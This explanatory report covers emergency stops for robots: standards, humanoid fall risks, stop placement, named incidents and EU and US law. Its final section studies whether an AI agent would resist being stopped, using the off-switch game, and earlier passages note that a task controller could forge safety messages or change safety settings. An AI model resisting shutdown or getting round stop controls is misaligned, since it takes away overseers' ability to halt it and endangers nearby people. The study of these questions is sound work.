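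Duplication helps less when both channels depend on the same part. Many buttons have their contacts on a block that clips into place behind them. If the block drops off inside the panel, the button still moves and latches, but it opens neither contact. Some manufacturers add another contact that opens when the block comes loose.

Many motor drives stay connected to the mains during an emergency stop and use a function called safe torque off, which blocks the rapid switching the drive needs to turn the motor. Springs apply the brakes on a robot's joints, and an electromagnet holds them open while the robot runs, so the brakes close when the power goes off.

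ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to give a separate start command. The driverless forklift in Washington State had this protection against restarting after an emergency stop but not after a sensor stop.

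The standard also forbids designers from using an emergency stop in place of a guard. Unlike a fence or a light beam, a stop button works only if someone notices the danger, decides to act and reaches the button in time.

### Braking first or cutting power at once

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while they brake the machine, then cuts their power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine but leaves the power on.

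An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 leaves the machine powered, so the machine can move again if its software fails. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause, such as an arm waiting with a part in position.

A category 0 stop can be less safe than a category 1 stop, partly because the machine may take longer to stop. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning for a long time after its motor loses power, whereas a powered motor could brake it to a stop in seconds. On a robot arm moving at full speed, clamping every brake at once jerks the joints and wears the brakes. The joints may also stop at slightly different moments, so the tool leaves its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the drives can slow all the joints together and keep the tool on its path.

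The drawback is that the braking usually depends on the ordinary drives and their software. A safety controller can start a timer when someone presses the button and cut the power when the time runs out, even if the machine hasn't slowed down. If the braking failed, an arm moving at one metre per second could travel another half metre during a half-second delay. Some drives reduce this risk by monitoring the deceleration and cutting power as soon as the machine isn't slowing as it should.

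### How often a stop may fail

Each performance level in ISO 13849-1 corresponds to a range of probabilities of dangerous failure. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the range for level d is 0.00001 to 0.0001 percent per hour. That is one failure every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running. Level c, the minimum for an emergency stop, allows up to three failures per million hours, or about one every 38 years.

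Those periods are long for one robot, but a large fleet can have dangerous failures every year. A thousand robots running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year. At the upper limit for level c, about 26 of their stops would fail dangerously each year, compared with about nine at the upper limit for level d. Regular testing also matters, because a dangerous failure hurts someone only if a person needs the stop before a test or inspection finds the fault.

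Designers estimate the level from the layout of the circuit, how long its parts last and what share of dangerous faults it detects. They must also guard against a single cause disabling both channels, as the loose contact block would. The calculation covers faults in the safety system, but it can't give the probability that someone will deliberately bypass the stop, or that a task controller that has permission to change the safety settings will do so.

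### A switch for people who let go or clench

A worker who programs a robot from inside its fence relies on the enabling device on the pendant, rather than the fence, for protection. The robot stops if the worker lets go of the device or squeezes it hard. After a hard squeeze, the switch stays off as it passes back through its middle position, so the robot can't restart until the worker has released the switch completely.

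Older pendants often had a two-position switch that let the robot move as long as someone pressed it. The switch stopped the robot if the worker fell or dropped the pendant, but not if the worker's hand tightened. Psychologists who filmed people's reactions to pistol shots in the 1930s found that the shoulders rose, the elbows bent and the fingers curled. A startled person holding a two-position switch might therefore have kept the robot running.

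The film evidence concerns the startle reflex in general and doesn't show how often workers holding pendants clench or let go, but the three-position switch stops the robot either way. The switch won't help someone who freezes without changing their grip, which is one reason robots also have an emergency stop on the pendant and a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second in the slower manual mode.

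An enabling device has another advantage when a machine might get in a person's way. A robot arm stops if it knocks the pendant out of the worker's hand, but it keeps going if it knocks the worker's hand away from a stop button.

### Three ways to carry the signal

With a hard-wired stop, the button's wires run directly to the safety relay or safety controller. The signal does not pass through the task controller, so a crashed or altered task program cannot prevent the relay from cutting power. The program can still affect the arm's speed and load when someone presses the button, and how well the arm brakes during a category 1 stop. The program can also move the arm in front of the button. If the task controller can write to the safety controller's settings, it might lengthen the delay before power goes off.

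A safety-rated wireless stop replaces the continuous wire with a continuous stream of messages. The hand-held unit reports many times a second that nobody has pressed the button. Each message carries a sequence number, the sender's identity and a checksum. If no valid message arrives within a set time, the machine stops. The messages can travel over ordinary radio or network equipment because losing or corrupting them leads to a stop.

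Agility Robotics, an American company, uses several of these methods on Digit, a two-legged robot that handles materials in factories and warehouses. In 2025, the company announced an emergency stop on the robot's body and a wireless pendant. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit also has a safety controller with level d functions and a protocol for safe communication over its network. According to heise online, the protocol carries emergency stop signals and sensor feedback.

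If a faulty task controller floods such a network with traffic, the robot should stop, because the safety messages will arrive late. Deliberate forgery is harder to rule out, because the checksums detect accidental errors, but a program that knows the message format can calculate a valid one. A task controller with access to the network could in principle forge the messages that a pendant sends when nobody has pressed it, unless cryptographic keys or a separate network prevent this.

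A stop command in ordinary software, such as a phone app, offers much weaker protection. It usually goes to the same computer that runs the task. If that computer hangs, the command may have no effect, and an altered program could discard it. The robot may also keep running when the connection is lost, so a flat phone battery could leave nobody able to command it. The app for the dancing robot in Cupertino seems to have been this kind of control.

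A manufacturer can also connect a physical red button to an ordinary input on the task controller, but then the button, like an icon on a screen, works only if the controller responds to it.

### Loads that drop and hands that stay trapped

A vacuum gripper loses suction after its pump stops, and an electromagnet drops its load almost as soon as the current ends. To keep the load from falling, designers can use springs that hold a gripper closed, a valve that keeps the vacuum in for a while, or a lifting magnet that needs current only to release the load.

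Brakes have a similar weakness because they take a moment to close. If a vertical axis lost its motor torque a tenth of a second before its brake closed, a freely falling load would drop about five centimetres, though gears and friction usually reduce the drop. In a category 1 stop, the motor can hold the load until the brake has closed, which avoids the drop.

Closing the brakes can also lock a robot arm on top of a trapped hand. Robot standards therefore require a way to move the joints without motor power, often by releasing the brakes one at a time. Rescuers have to support the arm first, because releasing a brake that holds the arm up may let it sink further onto the hand.

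The EU's Machinery Directive requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and to trigger or permit protective movements where necessary. An arm that backs away from a trapped hand before losing power could meet this requirement, as could a humanoid that lowers itself to the floor.

### Why a walking robot falls

A person who stops walking usually takes another step first, and so must a two-legged robot. In a simple model, engineers treat the robot as a single mass at height h above the foot it is standing on. To come to rest over its next foothold, a robot moving at speed v has to put its foot this far ahead of its centre of gravity:

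x = v√(h/g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot walking at one metre per second with its centre of gravity 0.9 metres above the ground, the distance is about 30 centimetres. If the robot loses power while its front foot is still in the air, it can't put the foot there and falls.

If a legged robot's power were cut, brakes could lock its joints, but it would still topple if its centre of gravity was ahead of its feet or if it was moving fast enough to carry it there. Without brakes, its knees and hips would fold. Even a robot that is standing still may fall, because it relies on its motors to make constant small corrections that keep it upright.

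Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by the technology chief of the safety company FORT Robotics, describes how a category 0 stop removes a walking robot's ability to catch itself or come down under control. The fall may be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the button. The article's example is a robot weighing 150 pounds (68 kilograms). If it were 1.7 metres tall and toppled like a rigid rod, it would release about 570 joules, roughly 50 times the kinetic energy of the robot arm in the earlier collision example, and its head would hit the floor at about seven metres per second. A robot that folded at the knees would land closer to its feet but release about as much energy.

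The same rigid robot, starting at rest with a lean of five degrees, would fall past 45 degrees in about a second. A person standing in front of it would have that long to realise it was falling and step aside.

Prather (2025), in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, ranks stability as the top safety concern for humanoids. Prather, a director at the standards organisation ASTM International, wants common measures of how steady a robot is and rules for how it should behave when it starts to lose its balance.

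Even a small humanoid can hit hard without falling. *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a guide to humanoid safety from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, reports measurements on a Unitree G1, which weighs 35 kilograms and is 1.32 metres tall. When the robot swung its hand downwards at normal speed, it struck the measuring device with about 190 newtons. Halving the swing time raised the force to about 500 newtons, more than the doubling that the simple spring model predicts. The robot produced up to 530 newtons when walking at about one metre per second.

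The institute used a 75-newton-per-millimetre measuring spring for all these tests. That matches ISO's stiffness value for a hand, but a chest is only a third as stiff. Under the spring model, the 530-newton collision would produce about 310 newtons on a chest, still slightly above ISO's limit of 280 for someone who can recoil. According to the guide, lighter collisions with the G1 would probably cause injuries that heal, but larger humanoids could cause permanent injuries. The guide lists a robot falling onto a person as a separate hazard and gives no measured force for it. A faulty movement or an empty battery could cause such a fall.

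Fraunhofer IPA also found that the G1 had no certified safety functions. That weakens the case for keeping a humanoid powered during a stop, because the uncertified software that keeps the robot upright may fail to stop it safely.

### What one shutdown guide asks of people

The *Shutdown Guide* for the X2, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot, instructs one or two people to steady the robot by a handle on its back during a normal shutdown. They put it into a fixed standing posture and slowly lower it to the floor, a step for which AgiBot recommends at least two people. They should wait until the robot is stable before switching it to zero-torque mode, in which its motors no longer hold the joints.

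AgiBot recommends switching its X2 robot to a damping mode before shutting it down. Damping generally makes each motor resist movement in proportion to its speed, so a robot that can't hold itself up should sink more slowly. Operators can also shut the X2 down while it sits on a stool 35 to 40 centimetres high with its back against a support.

In an emergency, the operator skips these precautions and switches the X2 directly to zero-torque mode from the hand controller. If the X2 is standing, it will presumably collapse unless someone is holding it, and it could fall on anyone close enough to do so. The effect on the joints is much like that of a category 0 stop, but the guide gives no safety rating for the controller or its radio link.

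The command for zero-torque mode is also a combination of three buttons. An operator has to remember it and press it while the robot is doing something alarming, and a similar combination selects damping mode instead. A large latching button would be easier to use, but it would not stop the robot from falling.

### What Digit 5 does near people

Agility's 2025 announcement included a category 1 stop for Digit, which partially addresses the danger of a walking robot falling when its power is cut. In this kind of stop, the robot has to reach a stable position before losing power. But earlier Digits still had to work behind barriers.

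In September 2026, the company unveiled Digit 5, designed to work near people without those barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, reports that the robot uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and can then stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

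Kneeling or sitting is a sensible protective movement because it lowers the robot's centre of gravity and gives it a wider base. The robot also has less far to fall if it then loses power. But it has to keep enough power and control to complete the movement, and someone could be standing where it would kneel. Folding legs also have pinch points. Digit 5 can carry up to 50 pounds, so the designer also has to consider what happens to the load.

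An Agility interviewee in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* said that the robot must recognise a person as a person, "not a stone pillar", before it powers off parts of itself. The detector is therefore part of the safety function, because the robot may not kneel if the detector misses someone. NVIDIA reports that Agility is building NVIDIA safety hardware and software into its detection system.

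A detector can miss a person in an unfamiliar pose or in bad light even when every component works, so the failure rates behind a performance level don't fully describe the detector's reliability. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* acknowledges part of this problem. The company plans to measure the performance of its AI models, find the causes of their failures and monitor robots in use for conditions its developers did not expect. These plans are reasonable, but they are not yet evidence of how often Digit 5 fails to detect a person.

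A person can also stop the robot directly. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that FORT is supplying a safety pendant that lets a manager "hit the brakes" on a robot instantly. Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027. Koetsier doesn't say whether the robot kneels when someone uses the pendant, or how long it stays powered.

FORT's technology chief argues in Machine Design that robots need more than a single controlled stop. Safety systems would estimate the risk from the robot's speed, the height of its centre of gravity and the friction of the floor, then slow, reroute or pause it. He sits on the American expert group that advises ISO on robot safety, but his company sells such systems. His argument is convincing for automatic responses, since a robot that collapsed whenever someone walked past would be useless and dangerous.

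The case for letting a legged robot's safety system override a stop is weaker when a person has requested the stop. The person may have seen something the sensors missed, such as a colleague's sleeve caught in the robot's hand. The safety system can control how the robot comes down, but if it can also prevent the stop, the person no longer has an emergency stop. A time limit would help, as it does for a robot arm. The robot could have a second or two to kneel before a separate circuit cut the power, even if it was still standing.

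### A standard for robots that can lose their balance

Existing standards don't deal well with this trade-off. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the main industrial robot standard does not address the risks of a robot moving around. Fraunhofer IPA says existing rules on emergency stops, handling loads during a stop and the safe condition after a loss of power are hard to apply to humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

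The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes robots with two or four legs and those that balance on wheels. A planned second part will cover complete applications.

In June 2026 the document was a committee draft, and ISO had opened consultation on it. The committee has to reach consensus before the text becomes a draft international standard, which then needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). A final draft must pass another vote with the same threshold. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version, on which work began in January 2026.

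*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by working group member Novanta, says the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Fraunhofer IPA also expects publication in 2028, a year after Digit 5 is due to ship. The group wants to specify what a safe robot must achieve and let manufacturers choose the method. This would allow different ways of lowering a robot safely, but buyers would need good tests to compare a robot that kneels with one that sits.

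The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid dancing in a restaurant, even though the diners have had no safety training. It also does not cover homes, or robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

### The suit against Figure AI

Figure AI, a Californian company, wants to put humanoid robots in homes. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

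Gruendel alleges that in an impact test in July 2025, the company's Figure 02 robot produced a force twenty times the threshold of pain. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The pain threshold varies by body part, so the multiple alone isn't enough to work out the force. Twenty times ISO's limit would be 1,300 newtons for the face and 5,600 newtons for a hand that is free to recoil.

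He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. According to Gizmodo, he says the company at first seemed to cooperate when he tried to add an emergency stop for staff near the robots, then largely abandoned the effort. *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (Kalil, 2025) lists the removal of an emergency stop certification among the complaint's allegations. If that is true, the robots might still have had a working stop, but nobody outside the company would have confirmed how reliable it was.

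A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported in early December 2026 that none of the claims had been tested at trial. The law firm DDG, in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), explains that the claims rest on California laws protecting employees who report safety problems. A court could therefore decide why Figure dismissed him without deciding how hard its robot can hit or whether its emergency stop was adequate.

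## Where must a stop control be, and can people reach it in time?

A stop button has to be close to people when something goes wrong, which is easier to arrange for a robot bolted to the floor than for one that can drive or walk away. Current rules specify a few dimensions and leave most decisions to whoever assesses the risks of the particular machine.

### Buttons on fixed machines

ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, calls for a stop device at every operator control station unless the risk assessment shows that one is unnecessary. *ISO13850*, a guide to the standard by the switch maker IDEC, quotes its examples of other suitable places, including entrances and exits, places where someone has to intervene in the machine, and loading areas where people and machines meet by design. The operator and anyone else who might need the device must be able to reach it directly and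 press it without danger. A hand-operated button should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor or platform.

The assembly bench at the start of this report probably breaks the rule about danger, because the worker has to reach through the robot's path to press the button, even though it may be at the right height and beside the right workstation. The driverless cart in Ohio that ran over a worker's hand had its safety switch underneath, which looks like a worse case of the same mistake.

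Designers also have to prevent accidental presses, preferably by putting the button away from busy areas. However, this often puts it farther from the people who need to reach it quickly. The alternative is a shroud, a raised collar around the button. According to IDEC, machine tools and food machinery could not have shrouds until ISO revised the standard in 2015, and designers should still avoid them where another measure would work. A shroud can also let a machine cover the button without pressing it, as the gripper did in the covered-button example.

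### How much one button stops

In principle, each emergency stop should halt the whole machine, but ISO lets a designer divide the machinery into sections when stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. A person standing at a button must then be able to tell which section it stops, and pressing one button must not disable another.

It is harder to make clear which section a stop button covers when the machines move around. A button on a warehouse wall might stop the nearest robot, every robot in the aisle or the entire fleet, and someone who sees a colleague in trouble has no time to work out which. The simplest solution is for every button to stop the whole fleet, but staff may hesitate to press a button that stops fifty robots.

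To prevent this kind of hesitation, ISO requires a design that lets a person decide to press the button without considering the consequences. A robot arm with good brakes can meet that requirement, but a humanoid that might topple onto the colleague can't unless it lowers itself first.

### Driverless trucks and other mobile robots

ISO's separate standard for driverless industrial trucks takes precedence over the general one where they differ. The truck standard relies mainly on the truck detecting people in its path. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reproduces part of a table that sets conditions according to the free space around the truck. One column shows whether a person must be able to reach a stop within 600 millimetres, roughly an arm's length.

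A truck needs no stop control within 600 millimetres' reach if it has more than 500 millimetres free in front and on both sides. This exemption applies even when the detection system is muted, but the truck must then slow to 0.3 metres per second and the floor needs markings or extra warnings. The reach requirement presumably matters in tighter spaces, where a truck can pin someone who has no room to step aside. The pallet stacker that killed the Virginia supervisor in 1992 left a gap of about 180 millimetres.

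Detection also has limits. TÜV Rheinland notes that the standard does not cover people who step sideways into a truck's path, so a stop that somebody else can press is still useful. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition, keeps the emergency stop and adds requirements for a normal stop and an "operational stop".

For other mobile robots in factories, the American standard is ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2020), reaffirmed in 2026 without technical changes. It emphasises risk assessment. The manufacturer documents the environment the robot is meant for and passes the safety information to the firm that installs it. The decision about where people can stop the robot therefore depends largely on how well the two firms communicate.

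ManualsLib's *HD-1500 Platform Assembly Instructions* describes a mobile robot with stop buttons on its sides and a connection for adding more. Pressing an added button brings the robot to a controlled stop before its motors lose power, and someone then has to reset it by hand. When the robot's laser scanner detects something, the robot makes a protective stop that resets automatically, so a person who steps in front of it only pauses it. The difference between these two kinds of stop proved fatal with the driverless forklift in Washington State, and a bystander has no obvious way of knowing about it.

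### From noticing to standstill

Suppose someone sees a mobile robot heading for a colleague, and the nearest stop button is on a post three metres away. They take a second to notice the danger and decide to act. Walking to the post at 1.6 metres per second takes 1.9 seconds, and the robot needs another half second to stop once they press the button. In total, this takes about 3.4 seconds.

A robot that kept moving at one metre per second until the last instant would travel 3.4 metres in that time. If it brakes steadily during the final half second, it covers slightly less:

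distance = v × (t_notice + d/w + t_stop/2) = 1 × (1 + 1.875 + 0.25) ≈ 3.1 metres

Here v is the robot's speed, d is the distance to the button and w is the person's walking speed. If the person is already holding a stop control, they don't have to walk to the button, and the robot stops after 1.5 seconds, having travelled 1.25 metres.

Putting the stop in the person's hand saves nearly two seconds, while halving the robot's braking time would save a quarter of a second. Slowing the robot helps in every case. At 250 millimetres per second, the limit for robots in manual mode, an arm would move about 0.8 metres before the person at the post stopped it, and about 0.3 metres before a programmer holding a pendant did.

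The walking speed in this example is optimistic. Engineers use 1.6 metres per second to work out how far a light curtain must be from dangerous machinery, because a fast walker is the worst case there, but the worst case for reaching a stop button is a slow walker. At one metre per second, the walk takes three seconds. One second is also a short time to react to something unexpected. American road designers allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice an obstacle and start braking. With the slower walk and reaction, the robot would take six seconds to stop.

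At very short range, a person cannot press a stop control in time, wherever it is placed. If a robot one metre away moves straight at the person holding the stop, it reaches them just as they decide to press. Only slower movement or automatic detection can help them, which is why ISO does not accept an emergency stop as a substitute for safeguards.

### On the robot, on a post, in the hand or on a phone

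The same calculation gives a rough comparison of possible places for the stop. Each row of the table assumes one second to notice, half a second of steady braking and a robot speed of one metre per second.

| Where the stop is | Time to get to it | Total time | Distance the robot travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the hand | 0 s | 1.5 s | 1.25 m |
| Worn on a belt | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | 1.75 m |
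| On a post 3 m away | 1.9 s | 3.4 s | 3.1 m |
| In a phone app | 5 s | 6.5 s | 6.25 m |
| On the body of a robot driving away, 3 m ahead | 6.7 s | 8.2 s | 7.9 m |

The times for the belt and the phone are guesses, and a phone already unlocked with the app open would be much faster. In the last row, the gap grows to four metres while the person reacts, and the person then closes it at only 0.6 metres per second.

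A button on the robot's body does badly in this comparison because the robot is moving away. It is far more useful when the robot has pinned someone or is thrashing in place. The button is always with the machine, and it's clear which robot it stops. But the person has to come within reach of the moving parts to press it. A low driverless cart also can't carry a button at the recommended height unless its maker adds a mast.

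A stop button on a post keeps the person clear of the robot, but it is only useful to people near the post. If the robot moves around freely, the signal has to travel the last part of the way by radio, so even a wired button doesn't give the robot a fully wired stop.

A hand-held stop is the fastest to use, as long as someone is holding it and it works. If a stop is on a detachable or wireless controller, ISO requires at least one more that is permanently available on the machine. People can also pick up an unplugged pendant whose red button does nothing, so the manufacturer has to light up the active buttons, cover the inactive ones or provide storage for controllers that are not in use.

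A stop command sent by radio could stop the wrong robot or none at all. A draft standard for wireless machine controls from IEC (2025), the international body for electrical standards, calls for checks that a command affects only the intended machine. It also covers how the machine should respond when communication fails and requires protection against cyberattacks.

Control Design, a trade magazine, quotes a specialist who suggests that maintenance staff wear wireless stops while troubleshooting live equipment. This seems a good use for them, since many of the American robot deaths happened during maintenance. A worn device that can only stop the machine is also safer than a full remote control. The demolition robot operator set the robot moving when he bumped the control at his waist, whereas bumping a worn stop would have halted it. Worn stops would cause more interruptions, though, and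 workers who find those annoying may not wear the device.

An ordinary phone app doesn't fit ISO's description of an emergency stop, which requires a single human action on a red device that is always available. Someone using an app has to take out the phone, unlock it and find the right screen, and the robot's computer may still not carry out the command.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

Employees at the Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino had their hands on a dancing robot but could not stop it quickly. News outlets covered the incident in March 2026, and VnExpress' *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* says it happened a few weeks before the article was published.

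A customer's two-minute video shows much of the struggle. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that the robot kept marching in place while three employees held it. TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue*, an opinion column, says one of the employees appears to be using a phone, as if trying to stop the robot through an app. According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, the robot kept going for another minute with sauce on its hand. Staff eventually deactivated it, and it froze partway through a dance move.

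Haidilao says the robot was not malfunctioning but that the limited space affected its movement. The customer who posted the video also thought the robot was too close to the table and had not struck it deliberately.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also lists the incident in its database of AI incidents, under the title *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026). The entry describes the robot's behaviour as uncontrolled and cites the staff's need to restrain it as evidence of a malfunction or a failure of control. This is weak evidence against the company's account, because much of the entry's text is AI-generated and staff would also have had to restrain a robot that was working properly but performing the wrong dance.

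Nobody has confirmed the robot's model, but The American Bazaar says it appears to be an AgiBot X2. The published accounts leave open whether the robot had a stop button, whether the staff knew about one, and whether the phone or something else finally stopped it. If it was an X2 and someone used the emergency command on its hand controller, its joints should have gone limp. A robot frozen in mid-move suggests the staff stopped it some other way.

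One employee held the robot from behind for much of the struggle, so a large button on its upper back would have been almost under their hand. Using a phone required a free hand and some attention, and that employee had little of either. TechCentral.ie makes a good point about the kill switch, but it goes a little too far in treating the switch as the only problem, because the robot also lacked any reliable way to avoid dancing within reach of a table.

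ABC7 News reports that the robot has since returned to work with slower dances and high-fives. The industrial standards don't cover restaurant robots, but ISO has another standard for service robots in homes and businesses. A revised edition has reached the approval stage as a final draft.

### Do people use the stop?

There are few direct measurements of how quickly workers press an emergency stop or how often they fail to press it. Much of the advice about stop controls rests on engineering judgement. For example, ISO discourages text on the button, and IDEC expects people to react faster to red and yellow together than to words, which they may not be able to read. This is plausible, but IDEC gives no timings.

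In a related case at Nagoya, the first officer could disconnect the autopilots using the controls in front of him, but he took about 30 seconds to do it, according to the flight recorders. He spent that time working out what the aircraft was doing and trying to correct it by other means. A single case can't give a typical delay, but it suggests that the one second in the timing example could be far too short when the machine's behaviour is confusing.

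The factory accidents also suggest that distance is often not the main obstacle. In Washington State, the forklift was already standing still, so the dock coordinator may have seen no need for a stop. In the 1984 die-casting accident, nobody noticed the trapped man for at least ten minutes. The supervisor in Virginia probably had no time to reach for anything. A nearer button might have made little difference in any of these cases. But the reports cover only cases in which things went wrong, and a well-placed button may have prevented many other accidents.

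Employers could find out more at little cost. Many safety controllers can record when someone presses a stop, and a factory could hold surprise drills in which a robot makes a harmless but unexpected movement and someone times the response. The results would show which button people go to first, which may not be the one assumed in the risk assessment.

### What EU law requires

Under the EU's Machinery Directive, people must be able to identify an emergency stop easily, see it clearly and reach it quickly. A European Commission document on stop devices explains that this requirement affects the type, number and location of emergency stops, because a split-second reaction may be crucial. The directive does not define "quickly" in metres or seconds.

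Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the Directive. According to Cristal Standards (2025), a blog on machine safety, the Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and ISO and its European counterpart are revising the basic standard on risk assessment to match. The Regulation keeps the rules on emergency stops and an older requirement, close to the subject of this report, that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. Stop controls must take priority over start controls.

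Under the new rules on autonomous machines, if a machine's behaviour can evolve through learning, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of safety functions in a way that could lead to danger, even while the machine is learning.

Where relevant, mobile machines that work autonomously need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine at a distance, stop or restart it, or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. This is a stronger safeguard than a stop button alone because the machine also stops if the person loses the means to control it.

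The Regulation is more flexible than the Directive about wireless controls. The Directive requires a machine to stop automatically when it no longer receives the correct signals, whereas the Regulation requires that a failed connection not lead to a hazardous situation. Under the Regulation, a two-legged robot that loses its signal could therefore sit down before it cuts its power.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires a way to stop AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article is less demanding about the control itself than machinery law is. It doesn't require a physical button or specify where the control should be, so a command on a screen could count as a similar procedure.

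The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The Omnibus also seems to have changed how the Act applies to machinery. Under the political agreement that preceded it, the Act would no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission could instead add AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation. If the Omnibus kept those terms, a robot maker's duty to provide a stop would come mainly from the Machinery Regulation and would start in January 2027 instead of August 2028.

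The Machinery Regulation may protect people who work near robots better than the AI Act, because it applies to the machine as a whole. The AI Act's high-risk class for products centres on AI that serves as a safety component, such as software that detects people. It might not cover an AI model that only plans a robot's tasks, even though such a model decides where the robot puts its arm.

### What US workplace law requires

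The United States has no workplace regulation specific to robots. OSHA's robot chapter is guidance for its inspectors and refers employers to a voluntary industry standard from 2012. Federal law does generally require employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. An inspector could use the industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised, so a missing or unreachable stop button could still lead to a citation.

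OSHA is much more specific about some older machines. Its regulation on rubber mills, in which heavy rollers can draw in a worker's hand, requires a safety trip at the front and back of each mill. One permitted type is a rod no more than 72 inches above the level where the operator stands. A worker being pulled towards the rollers can stop them by hitting the rod. No federal rule specifies a comparable position for a robot's stop control.

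The lockout regulation matters most for people who repair robots. It requires employers to isolate a machine's energy sources and lock them off before servicing. A push button does not count as an isolating device, so a technician who only presses the emergency stop before climbing in has not complied. The regulation exempts minor, routine tasks during production if the employer protects the worker in another effective way.

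IDEC recommends stop buttons that each worker can padlock after pressing, so that nobody outside can reset the machine. Such a button could have helped the 18-year-old maintenance worker whose colleague restarted a robot from the control panel in 2024, if the worker had pressed and locked it before going in. But ISO does not accept an emergency stop as protection against unexpected start-up, and the padlock would not satisfy the American lockout rule either. The button is still useful as an extra barrier for someone who is going in anyway.

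OSHA lists restaurants among the workplaces where robots are starting to appear. The three employees who held the robot in Cupertino were at work, so workplace safety law protected them, but not the customers filming from their tables.

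## Would an AI agent resist being stopped?

An agent working towards a goal usually gets less done if someone switches it off halfway, so it has a reason to keep running even if its designers never gave it a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Having this reason doesn't mean the agent will interfere with a stop control, because it may also have learned to value other things, including doing what people ask.

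### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot's incentive to resist being switched off as a game between the robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

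Suppose the robot's planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human will allow the good action and stop the bad one, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Leaving the switch alone therefore yields 4 more than acting at once, because the human prevents an average loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

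Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human to decide whether to switch it off, and that it gains by waiting whenever it is uncertain whether its action would turn out good or bad. The proof depends on the robot treating a press of the switch as evidence that its plan was a mistake. If it treats the press as a random event, waiting can never beat the better of its other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

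A robot has no incentive to let a human stop it when it is certain that its action is good and the human sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot is sure that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops it 10% of the time, waiting for the human's decision yields 9 on average and acting immediately yields 10. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible because the car knows roughly what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

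Between these extremes there is a simple rule. Say the robot is confident to degree q that the action is good, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. With payoffs of +10 and −10, waiting yields 10(q − e) and acting yields 10(2q − 1), so:

waiting is better when e < 1 − q

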